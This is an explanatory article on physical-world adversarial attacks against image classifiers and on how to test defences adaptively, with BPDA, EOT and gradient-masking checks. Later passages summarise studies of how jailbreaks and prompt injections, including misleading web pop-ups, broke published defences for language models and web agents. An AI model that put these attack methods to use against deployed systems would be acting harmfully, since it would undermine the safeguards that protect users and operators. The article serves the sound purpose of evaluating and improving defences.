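# Evaluating defences against physical-world attacks, and what a narrow threat model can support

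## Physical attacks, the defences built against them, and what a threat model states

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "banana" or "stop sign". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors found that they could change the label by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers then developed many more attacks, as well as many defences.

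Early attacks assumed an attacker who could edit the image file. That assumption is often wrong for camera-based systems. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign probably can't get into the car's computer, but can put a sticker on the sign. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has recorded the scene, from physical attacks, which change the object or interfere with the lens beforehand.

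Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the difference as a formula. In a digital attack the model receives $x+\delta$, where $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the attacker's change. In a physical attack it receives

$$x + R(M(\delta),\, c)$$

Here $M$ is the manufacturing step, such as printing the pattern, $R$ is the step in which the camera turns the finished object back into pixels, and $c$ is the set of conditions when the picture is taken, such as light, distance and angle. The attacker chooses $\delta$ but usually has little control over $c$. Manufacture and photography both distort the pattern, but attackers have methods for designing patterns that still work after both steps.

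A physical-only defence is claimed to work against people who change objects or scenes, with no claim made about people who edit image files. The value of such a claim depends on exactly what it covers and how hard anyone has tried to refute it.

### Four early attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, started from ordinary digital attacks and simply printed the results. Their cheapest attack, the "fast" method, takes one step:

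$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

$J$ measures the model's error on image $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows which direction to change each pixel value to raise the error, and the attack moves each value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. For each setting, the researchers printed 102 images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and ran the cropped photographs through Inception v3, a standard classifier of the time. With $\epsilon$ at 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, Inception correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones.

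A more refined attack did much worse on printed images. It took many small steps towards the label the model rated least probable, and it cut accuracy on the image files to 1.0%. After the images were printed and photographed, accuracy recovered to 60.0%. An attack's strength on files is therefore a poor guide to its strength on prints, at least when the attacker makes no allowance for the printer, as was deliberately the case here.

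Kurakin and colleagues altered pictures printed on paper, whereas *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) altered something a person could wear. The researchers printed patterned eyeglass frames on glossy paper, at a cost of about 22 cents a pair, and fixed them to real glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. Three of the researchers then wore them in a room without outside windows to test them against face-recognition networks trained to recognise them. A "dodging" attack succeeded if the network identified the wearer as anyone else. An "impersonation" attack succeeded only if the network identified the wearer as one particular person, whom the researchers had picked at random.

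Dodging worked in at least 97% of the photographs for five of the six pairings of wearer and network. In the sixth, the normal frames failed completely. The paper's tentative explanation is that this wearer was the only person with glasses in that network's training photographs, so glasses of any pattern made the network more likely to identify him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, raised his success rate to 80%. Impersonation results varied more, with two pairings reaching 100%, two about 88%, and two about 16%.

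Road signs are a harder setting because the camera moves. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that passers-by might take for graffiti. They designed the stickers with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) to make a sign classifier return "Speed Limit 45". The classifier did so in 100% of lab photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a phone on a moving car.

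The lab result comes from fifteen photographs, taken at 5 to 40 feet and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the road test, the researchers drove towards the sign from about 250 feet, at no more than 20 miles an hour, and kept every tenth frame. They had trained the classifier themselves, on 17 types of American sign, and they cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With a partly random crop, the attack's success rate fell to 70% on average. The stickers therefore fooled a classifier that received images already cropped to the sign. The study did not test a detector, which has to find the sign in a street scene first, although the same group attacked one in later work.

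Each of these attacks was designed for a particular picture, face or sign. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead made a round sticker that works in any scene, so the attacker need not know the scene in advance. Placing it beside a banana changes the classifier's output from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. Anyone can download and print the pattern. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which presents a defence, credits Brown and colleagues with introducing the patch attack. In general, an adversarial patch is a confined region of an image or object whose content an attacker has optimised to make a model err.

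The evidence for the printed version is limited, given how well known it is. Brown and colleagues measured success rates by digitally pasting the patch into 400 test images for each patch size. For the physical sticker, they provide photographs and a video but no success rate. The sticker had some effect on a phone app whose model they had not seen, but only when it filled a large share of the picture.

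### Defences that answer these attacks

Defences built only for physical attacks fall into four families. Some try to remove the patch by finding a suspicious region and blanking it out or repainting it before the image reaches the classifier. Others only detect the patch, then raise an alarm or refuse to return a label. A third family uses adversarial training, which generates attacks against the model as it learns and trains it to give the right label anyway. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) does this with rectangles of adversarial pixels pasted over the training images. Defences in the fourth family, such as *PatchCleanser*, prove that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer for a given image.

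Wei and colleagues call the first three kinds of defence empirical, because the only evidence for them is that attacks have failed, and the last kind certified. They also report that the defences in their survey mainly address patches, and that research on defending against projected light or 3D-printed objects was too sparse to review systematically. A defence described as working "against physical attacks" therefore often addresses only patches.

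### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which a defence is claimed to work. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence and argue that, without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Once the threat model is stated, an attack that succeeds within its limits refutes the claim. An attack that goes beyond them does not, though it may still show that the defence is of little use.

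The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a specific wrong label. A targeted success rate can therefore understate how often the classifier fails. In one test, Eykholt and colleagues altered the arrow on a Right Turn sign and reached the target label in 11 of 15 photographs, a targeted success rate of 73.33%. The classifier labelled the other four photographs "Yield" or "Added Lane", so it got all 15 wrong.

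A white-box attacker knows the model's full details, while a black-box attacker can only send it queries or attack a substitute model. An attacker may also have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained weights. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker at least knows how the defence works, a convention called Kerckhoffs' principle.

A threat model has to limit the attacker's capabilities. An attacker with no limits could corrupt the network's weights or swap the stop sign for a real speed-limit sign, and no classifier could be blamed for the result. Research on digital attacks usually limits the size of the total change, measured by a norm. An ℓp-bounded attack may change every pixel, provided that $\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon$. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$. A patch attack is limited by area, so the attacker may make any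 change inside a region of a certain size but none outside it. Researchers often simulate patch attacks on digital images. A simulated attack counts as physically realizable if it makes only changes that somebody could make on a real object.

The early attacks differ on all three points.

| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Any wrong label, or the least likely one | White-box, plus a demonstration on a phone app | Every pixel of a picture, by at most 16 of 255, before printing |
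| Sharif and colleagues | Dodging or impersonation | Mainly white-box | Printable colours on eyeglass frames |
| Eykholt and colleagues | A chosen wrong sign | White-box | Stickers or a poster, on the sign's surface only |
| Brown and colleagues | A chosen label in any scene | White-box, or trained on other models | One patch of any content, anywhere in view |

A threat model also lists what the attacker cannot do. Sharif and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who cannot tamper with the training data and can change only what the trained system sees. Even a single application allows many combinations of assumptions. *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for testing face recognition, varies the kind of change (pixels or accessories), the attacker's knowledge of the training data and of the architecture, the goal (dodging or impersonation), and whether one pattern must work for many faces. A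 system could do well in one of these settings and badly in another, so a single "robustness" score would not mean much.

### Robust accuracy, and why a test can only overstate it

The attack set $A(x)$ contains every altered version of image $x$ that the threat model allows, including $x$ itself. Given $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, the robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{RA}_A(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

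The bracket equals 1 when the classifier gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 0 if any allowed change causes an error. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under the worst attack in the set, and it cannot exceed accuracy on clean images. Carlini and colleagues express the same idea as the average, over inputs, of the largest loss the attacker can cause. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, robust accuracy is one minus that average.

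In a physical attack, the attacker controls the sticker but not the viewing conditions. If a sticker works at 10 feet but fails at 40, whether the attack counts as successful depends on how the system uses its camera frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a vote over several frames, so they reported the share of frames in which one sticker worked. Their 84.8% is an average over viewing conditions. An evaluator who wants a worst case has to say whether it covers only the choice of sticker or the camera position too.

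Almost nobody can compute the minimum in the formula exactly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so an attacker who may move each value by no more than 2 in either direction still has up to $5^{150528}$ candidate images. Trying changes at random is no substitute, because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find it at once.

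Evaluators run an attack, which searches the set of changes the threat model allows but tries only a small fraction of them. If the attack finds a change that causes an error, the classifier is not robust on that image. If it finds none, an untried change may still cause one. The test can therefore count an image as robust when it isn't, but never the reverse, so accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A classifier that keeps 80% accuracy under an attack has a robust accuracy of at most 80%, and it could be zero.

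Adding attacks tightens the bound if the evaluator combines their results image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 10 out of 100, and another succeeds on images 6 to 15. Each alone leaves 90% accuracy, but an attacker who can use either succeeds on 15 images and leaves 85%. Reporting the lower of the two averages would still give 90%, so Carlini and colleagues ask for results per example.

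A reported robust accuracy can be higher than the true one simply because the attacks did not search thoroughly enough. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares its models with some that Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had trained earlier that year, and remarks that the earlier models' robust accuracies might fall if the same attacks were rerun from several random starting points.

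### Larger attack sets, and sets that merely overlap

If attack set $B$ contains attack set $A$, robust accuracy against $B$ cannot be higher than against $A$. Any change in $A$ that makes the classifier mislabel an image is also in $B$, and the extra changes in $B$ can only add errors.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 images when nobody interferes. If the smaller set of attacks allows only patches of a certain size, and attackers can use them to defeat 20 images, robust accuracy is 80%. If the larger set also allows small changes to every pixel, and attackers can now defeat those 20 images and another 40, robust accuracy is 40%. Both figures are correct, but the 80% applies to attackers who use only patches. If attackers can also make other changes, the 80% figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

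Measured accuracy sometimes rises when the attacker is allowed larger changes, usually because the attack's search failed to find the worst ones. Kurakin and colleagues reported that accuracy on the image files under one iterative attack was 12.7% with $\epsilon$ at 4 and 28.4% with $\epsilon$ at 16, even though every change allowed at 4 is also allowed at 16. Some of this may be chance, since each experiment drew its own 102 images. But the attack also returns only one candidate per image, which may not be the worst one. One of the basic sanity checks listed by Carlini and colleagues is that a larger budget should raise the attack's success rate. If it does not, the evaluator should suspect a problem with the attack before concluding that the defence works.

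Patch attacks and ℓp-bounded attacks overlap, but neither set contains the other. Kurakin and colleagues compared their work with the eyeglass frames, noting that Sharif and colleagues could change a few pixels by a lot, while they themselves could change all pixels by a little. Brightening a whole image by 2 out of 255 is an allowed ℓ∞ change but not a patch, while turning a black square white is an allowed patch but far exceeds any small ℓ∞ limit. A faint change confined to a small square belongs to both sets.

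One can of course enlarge the norm limit until it takes in every patch, but it then takes in nearly everything. A patch over 6.5% of a 224 by 224 colour image can produce an ℓ2 change of about 99, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues, illustrating what a stated claim looks like, use an ℓ2 limit of 1.5. (The ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels and ignores by how much they change, is an exception: a limit equal to the patch's area covers every patch of that size.)

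Physical attacks can use small changes as well as patches. The prints of Kurakin and colleagues, for example, were ℓ∞-bounded. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats their set-up with limits from 2 to 16 out of 255 but, unlike the earlier work, reports that printing destroyed unadapted attacks and the classifier recovered the right labels. When the attack accounted for the printer's distortion, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. The new printout held only six images, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a defence that handles only patches does not cover all printed attacks.

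Robustness to one set of perturbations does not bring robustness to the other, as two toy classifiers show. Both label grey images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, as "bright" or "dark" using a threshold of 0.5. One applies the threshold to the mean pixel value and the other to the median. The attacker may either blacken a patch of 10% of the pixels or darken every pixel by 8/255, about 0.03.

If an image's pixels are all 0.54, uniform darkening lowers the mean to about 0.51, and the mean classifier still labels the image bright. The black patch lowers the mean to 0.486, which flips the label. The median classifier shows the opposite pattern on an image whose pixels are all 0.52. The patch leaves the median at 0.52 because it covers only a tenth of the pixels, but uniform darkening lowers the median to about 0.49 and flips the label.

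*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* took standard defences designed for ℓp-bounded attacks, tested them on the eyeglass and stop-sign attacks, and found them significantly less robust than a network trained against pasted rectangles. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) report that a defence tailored to one type of change sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to others, and they prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. Their proof covers several ℓp norms and spatial changes such as rotation, but not patches, so it is only a reason to suspect a similar trade-off for patches.

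Carlini and colleagues accept that ℓp robustness does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they think it "almost certainly the case" that a model without ℓp robustness will also fail under more realistic threat models. That may well have been true of the networks of 2019. But it does not follow from the definitions, as the median classifier shows, and anyone who builds a physical-only defence is counting on exceptions.

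## Why a defence must be tested by an attacker who knows it

A failed attack cannot prove that a defence is robust, but it is some evidence of robustness. That evidence is stronger if the attack would have been likely to succeed against a weak defence.

An attack written for another system may have very little chance against a new defence. Its designers chose the step size, number of steps and measure of error to suit older models, and the new defence can make those choices unsuitable without making the model harder to fool. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) propose an informal "no-free-lunch theorem": for any given attack, it is possible to build a defence that stops it but is not robust. For example, a program that recognises the toaster sticker published by Brown and colleagues and paints over it would stop that sticker every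 time, but would do nothing about a new sticker made by the same method.

Carlini and colleagues therefore hold that a defence must resist non-adaptive attacks, but that doing so is very limited evidence that it works. They see no justification for studying a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is unaware of the defence. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against this one. They later regretted not saying so explicitly, and they discourage other researchers from citing that work to justify zero-knowledge tests.

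Failing such a test is conclusive, though. One 2018 method tried to detect adversarial examples by measuring an input's distance from its neighbours. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) got past it with high-confidence examples they had made against the undefended classifier, without needing to attack the detector.

### What a defender may keep secret

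In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, an idea cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Security should depend on keeping the key secret rather than the design, because the army can change a leaked key more easily than a leaked design.

A machine-learning defence may also have a key, if the key meets two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set. It must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each image meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector that the system adds to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

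A company can keep trained weights on its own servers, but replacing them gives less protection than changing a key. It means training a new model, and adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another even when the architecture and training data differ. Athalye and colleagues accept a threat model in which the weights are secret, but say that any convincing one should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

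### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the model's error. Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides or distorts this gradient without removing the model's mistakes. The attack then fails because it searches in the wrong direction, and the evaluator records high accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, and describe three ways it can happen. Gradients are "shattered" when the defence includes a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative. They are "stochastic" when the defence makes random choices, so the gradient for one choice is a poor guide to the next. They can also vanish or explode when the defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input.

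The designers may not have intended any of this. Some added randomness or a cleaning step because they believed it would remove the attacker's changes. When standard attacks failed, they took that as confirmation.

### An adaptive evaluation, step by step

The tester begins by working out which part of the defence makes attacks fail. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper, then its source code, and wrote down hypotheses before attacking anything. One defence they tested combined several random encoding and decoding models, four error terms for each class and a test that rejected unusual inputs. They found that only one of the four terms had much influence on the result. They attacked that term, adjusting the attack to get past the rejection test, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1%.

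The attack must cover the whole pipeline, from the raw image to the final label. One defence compressed each image to discard changes to a small number of pixels, but its designers had not tried an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues rewrote the compression step so that gradients could pass through it, then attacked the compression and the classifier together. They needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 in earlier work on a model with no defence.

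The attacker must also choose a loss function, the quantity they try to increase. It should rise only when the attack is getting closer to its goal. One defence paired a classifier with a separate detector for each class, and its designers tested it with an attack meant to fool every detector at once. That is harder than necessary, because only the detector for the class the classifier predicts can reject the image. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn and kept the best result, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

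An attacker needs a different method when a defence includes a step without a useful derivative. Many defences clean the image with a function $g$ and pass the result to an ordinary classifier $f$, so the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. Suppose $g$ rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore never changes the image, although raising the pixel to 0.56 would make it round to 0.6 and might change the label.

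Athalye and colleagues solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to get the output, but replaces $g$ with a similar, smooth function when it works backwards to calculate the gradient. A cleaning step returns roughly the image it received, so the simplest replacement is a function that changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

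The attacker takes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses it to change the original. In the rounding example, that gradient shows whether a brighter or darker pixel would increase the error, and a few small steps can carry the value past 0.55. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more of them. The replacement belongs only in the backward calculation. When the researchers also used it in the forward one, the attack became many times weaker or failed altogether. (Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, two early defences against patches, also alter the image before classifying it.)

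An attacker facing a random defence averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers called an attack over a wide range of random choices "computationally impossible", and accuracy was 32.8% under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. If an attack on a random defence fails, the tester can fix the random choice and try again, and if the attack still fails, it probably has a bug.

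The tester now has to check whether masking remains by comparing attacks whose expected order of strength is known. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker without it can, so gradient-based attacks should normally beat attacks that only send queries or that reuse examples from another model. They should also beat random guessing, and an attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step. If the weaker attack does better, the stronger one is probably following misleading gradients.

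Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, against an attack that had full access to the model and could change each pixel by up to about 8 out of 255. But in the designers' own results, examples made on a different model, without access to the defended one, reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce it to 30%, lower than the 47% that adversarial training achieved by itself.

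Gradient-free attacks can also miss weaknesses in a defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that they often fail against randomised defences, so gradient-based and gradient-free attacks may both be faulty even when their results agree.

The last check is to strengthen the attack until the model's accuracy falls to chance. An attacker who may change every pixel by half the full range can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. One defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that limit, which Tramèr and colleagues call a tell-tale sign of gradient masking. Their own attack, which changed each pixel by at most 0.031 of the range, cut the defence's accuracy from a reported 57% to 5%. For a patch, the equivalent check would be to enlarge it until it covers the whole picture.

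Attacks can also fail because they stop too early. A defence built from several deliberately different networks had usable gradients, but its original test ran for only ten short steps and left 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, raising the number of steps to 250 gave 10%, and three attempts per image gave 7%. A different attack succeeded on the remaining images.

Carlini and colleagues include these checks in a checklist with many others. They ask designers to release their code and trained models, report accuracy on clean images and give every setting of every attack. Designers should not test only with the attack used in training, since the model may have adapted to that one alone, and they should also attack a copy of the model without its defensive parts to confirm that the attack works at all. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically,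 because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not.

### The record

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. One was the neighbour-distance detector, which its designers had not intended as a full defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. All the attacks stayed within the papers' stated threat models. They reduced six of the seven to 9% accuracy or less and partly broke the other, succeeding 45% of the time. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held.

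The study took every paper that met its criteria, so it gives a fair idea of the failure rate at one leading conference. Tramèr and colleagues did not choose their thirteen defences by how the attacks turned out, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. The share of defence papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Most of the thirteen papers included such tests, and it is troubling that the new attacks still substantially weakened every defence.

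| Defence | Accuracy before the new attack | After it |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | 5% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, classifier plus detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, detectors only | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup Inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% |

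The rows can't be used to rank the defences because the limits on the attacker differ between them. The results show that "broken" can mean several things. Mixup Inference kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but adversarial training alone gives 42.5%, so the new part of the defence added almost nothing. The k-Winners design left its network less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

The same pattern appeared in defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden output, and prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed collection of old attacks or a generic search. The new tests used automated searches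 that adapted after each failure and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. The rate for one defence rose from 2% to 96%, and the rate for a comparatively resistant filter was still 71%.

Those figures are not comparable across defences, because the researchers followed each paper's own test procedure where they could and picked the attack they thought most likely to work. That is the right choice for testing whether the original claims held.

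The newest study, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), has a more ambiguous main result. It tested defences for AI agents that operate websites against misleading pop-ups. Adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of page elements. But a fixed pop-up, prepared without regard to the defence, succeeded at least 87% of the time in 16 of the 21 configurations. Adapting the attack made a large difference in only four configurations. The largest increase was against a detector called SnapGuard, where the success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on one type of agent.

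So the average mainly reflects defences that hardly worked. The four large jumps are better evidence for adaptive testing, because in those cases a fixed test would have overstated how well the defence worked. Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages, which reduced success from about 90% to zero. However, the starting figures are for the fixed pop-ups, and the retrained detector flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. Athalye and colleagues would ask for a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, because it is a new defence.

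### Attackers who know less

Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign probably has no copy of the car's neural network and no intention of calculating a gradient, so it may seem unfair to judge a defence by an attacker who has the network and can calculate its gradients.

An attacker can lack a model's weights and still know how the defence works. Zhang and colleagues obtained the results above with an adaptive attacker that had a description of each defence, no weights or gradients, and at most ten tries per page. They then showed pages that had worked, unchanged, to agents running two other models. The attacks' average success rates ranged from 83.9% to 94.7%.

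Even if attackers really do not know how a defence works, their ignorance may not protect it much. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called MELON, which relies partly on a hidden instruction that the attacker is not supposed to know. A search with no explicit knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one with full knowledge, so secrecy helped but not nearly enough. Secrecy may help more with other defences. Athalye and colleagues accept that one defence they broke, which rebuilds an image from pieces of clean images, might be stronger against an attacker who lacks the exact details.

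Testers can use gradients to search for successful attacks without predicting how criminals work. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand less informed attackers using the same changes, but a defence that withstands less informed attackers may still fail against one with full knowledge. A defence also gains little from being slow to break. Athalye and colleagues do not count a defence that takes ten seconds to break as more robust than one that takes one second, and Nasr and colleagues say the same of any defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

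The objection does justify the narrower claim that a defence stops opportunists. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks, even though determined attackers get past them. Calling a defence robust against stickers is a much bigger claim, because it includes attackers who have studied the defence. They have plenty of time to do so once the defence is published or the product is on sale.

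### Testers who are not good enough

A failed adaptive attack may show only that the tester gave up too soon. This is a real concern, because most of the thirteen designs had passed adaptive tests run by their own designers. Few people are keen to break a defence they have spent months building, and designers may also have less practice at attacking than at building.

Readers can sometimes tell from the published results that an attack was weak. The Mixup Inference paper reported an adaptive attack that did no better than its non-adaptive ones, which should have prompted a closer check. In the evaluation of a speech recognition defence, the original attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error and found several details to correct. Their corrected attack succeeded every time, with only slightly more distortion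 than was needed against an undefended system.

A new attack can be faulty, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying it first on defences already known to be broken, or on a deliberately weakened model. They also want outsiders to repeat the evaluation. By their count, there was only one paper re-evaluating old defences for every ten proposing new ones. Published code makes re-evaluation easier. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

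Precautions like these make a failed attack much more informative. A defence whose code has been public for years, and which several experienced groups have tried and failed to break, has far better support than one that only its designers have attacked.

### Can the adaptive attacker be automated?

A good automatic attacker would make weak testers less of a problem, but Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool would ever be able to evaluate defences comprehensively. They compared their hand-made attacks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that runs without adjustment. AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where the hand-made attacks broke the defence completely. It could not be applied directly to many of the others, such as those that detect and reject suspicious images.

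*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that partly automates this work by assembling an attack for each defence from reusable parts. Its attacks were much stronger than AutoAttack on ten of the 24 defences tested and about as strong or stronger on the other 14. The tool still depended on components that people had developed for earlier attacks.

AI agents can in principle do more, because they can read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 51 implementations of published image defences, counting an attack as successful if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best agent succeeded against 11 of the 51, or 21%. Another agent succeeded against 18 of 24 similar defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

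The best agent failed on more defences at each step of an adaptive evaluation. It got 31 of the 51 running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack work on 11. In one case it could not differentiate a component, so it invented a gradient that added up the pixel values. When gradients existed but were misleading, it never found the right repair. Much of the trouble was more mundane. For example, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library.

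Those agents used models from early 2025, so the 21% is not a current limit. Work from 2026 goes further, though mostly on language models. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised general attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, largely by recombining and tuning those methods, and the paper proposes automated research of this kind as a minimum standard for testing defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) offers a cheap automated test that adapts prompt injections to each defence. Some of the ten defences it examined still gave protection, especially those that restrict the system around the model instead of relying on the model or a filter to recognise an attack.

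Some adaptive attacks can now be automated, but Tramèr and colleagues' practical advice still holds because a person may succeed where an automated attacker fails. Nasr and colleagues gave a selection of tasks to both their automated search and human contestants. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded on every task.

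## Adaptive attacks on defences against patches

Most of the image defences in those studies dealt with attackers who change every pixel slightly. An attacker with a patch can change only a small area, but can set its pixels to any colour. A square patch 42 pixels wide covers about 2% of the image that the Inception v3 classifier receives, which gives the attacker control of 5,292 of the 268,203 colour values. One group that designed an early patch defence argued that so small an area would greatly limit adaptive attacks, but two years later another group showed that it was large enough for them to work.

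### Two early defences

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that values inside a typical patch change abruptly from one pixel to the next. Their defence, Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS), therefore finds such regions and darkens them before the image reaches the classifier. "Gradient" here means the difference between neighbouring pixels, not the gradient of the model's error.

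LGS first measures the local change at each pixel, where $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal and vertical directions:

$$\|\nabla x(a,b)\| = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

It rescales these values so that the smallest in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. It then goes through the image in overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets the values to zero in any block whose average is 0.1 or less. The result is a map $g(x)$ of suspicious pixels, and LGS multiplies the image by its complement:

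$$T(x) = x \odot \big(1 - \lambda\, g(x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $\lambda$ sets the strength, and $\lambda g(x)$ is capped at 1. At the strongest setting, $\lambda = 2.3$, a pixel turns black once its value in the map reaches about 0.43. A pixel in a block with little contrast does not change.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Inception v3 had 75.6% accuracy without an attack and 11.0% with a 42-pixel patch. LGS raised accuracy under attack to 70.9% and reduced accuracy on clean images by less than five points. The researchers also ran an adaptive attack that used BPDA to get past the cleaning step. On 1,000 images, it succeeded 88% of the time without a defence, 73% to 83% with four general-purpose cleaning methods, and only 18% with LGS. Naseer and colleagues explained that LGS suppresses the patch almost to zero, which leaves the attack very little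 gradient to work with. That explanation raises the concern that LGS may be masking gradients, which can make an attack fail even when the model is still vulnerable.

Digital Watermarking (DW), which Jamie Hayes published in the same year, uses the gradient of the classifier's loss, which is large for pixels that strongly influence the error. A patch has to outweigh the real object in the scene, so its pixels tend to concentrate a lot of influence in a small area. DW looks for an unusually dense region of large gradients and masks it.

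The drawback is that in a picture with no patch, the most influential region is usually the object. When Naseer and colleagues tried DW on the ImageNet photographs, accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6% to 52.8%. Accuracy was higher under attack with a 42-pixel patch, at 67.7%.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

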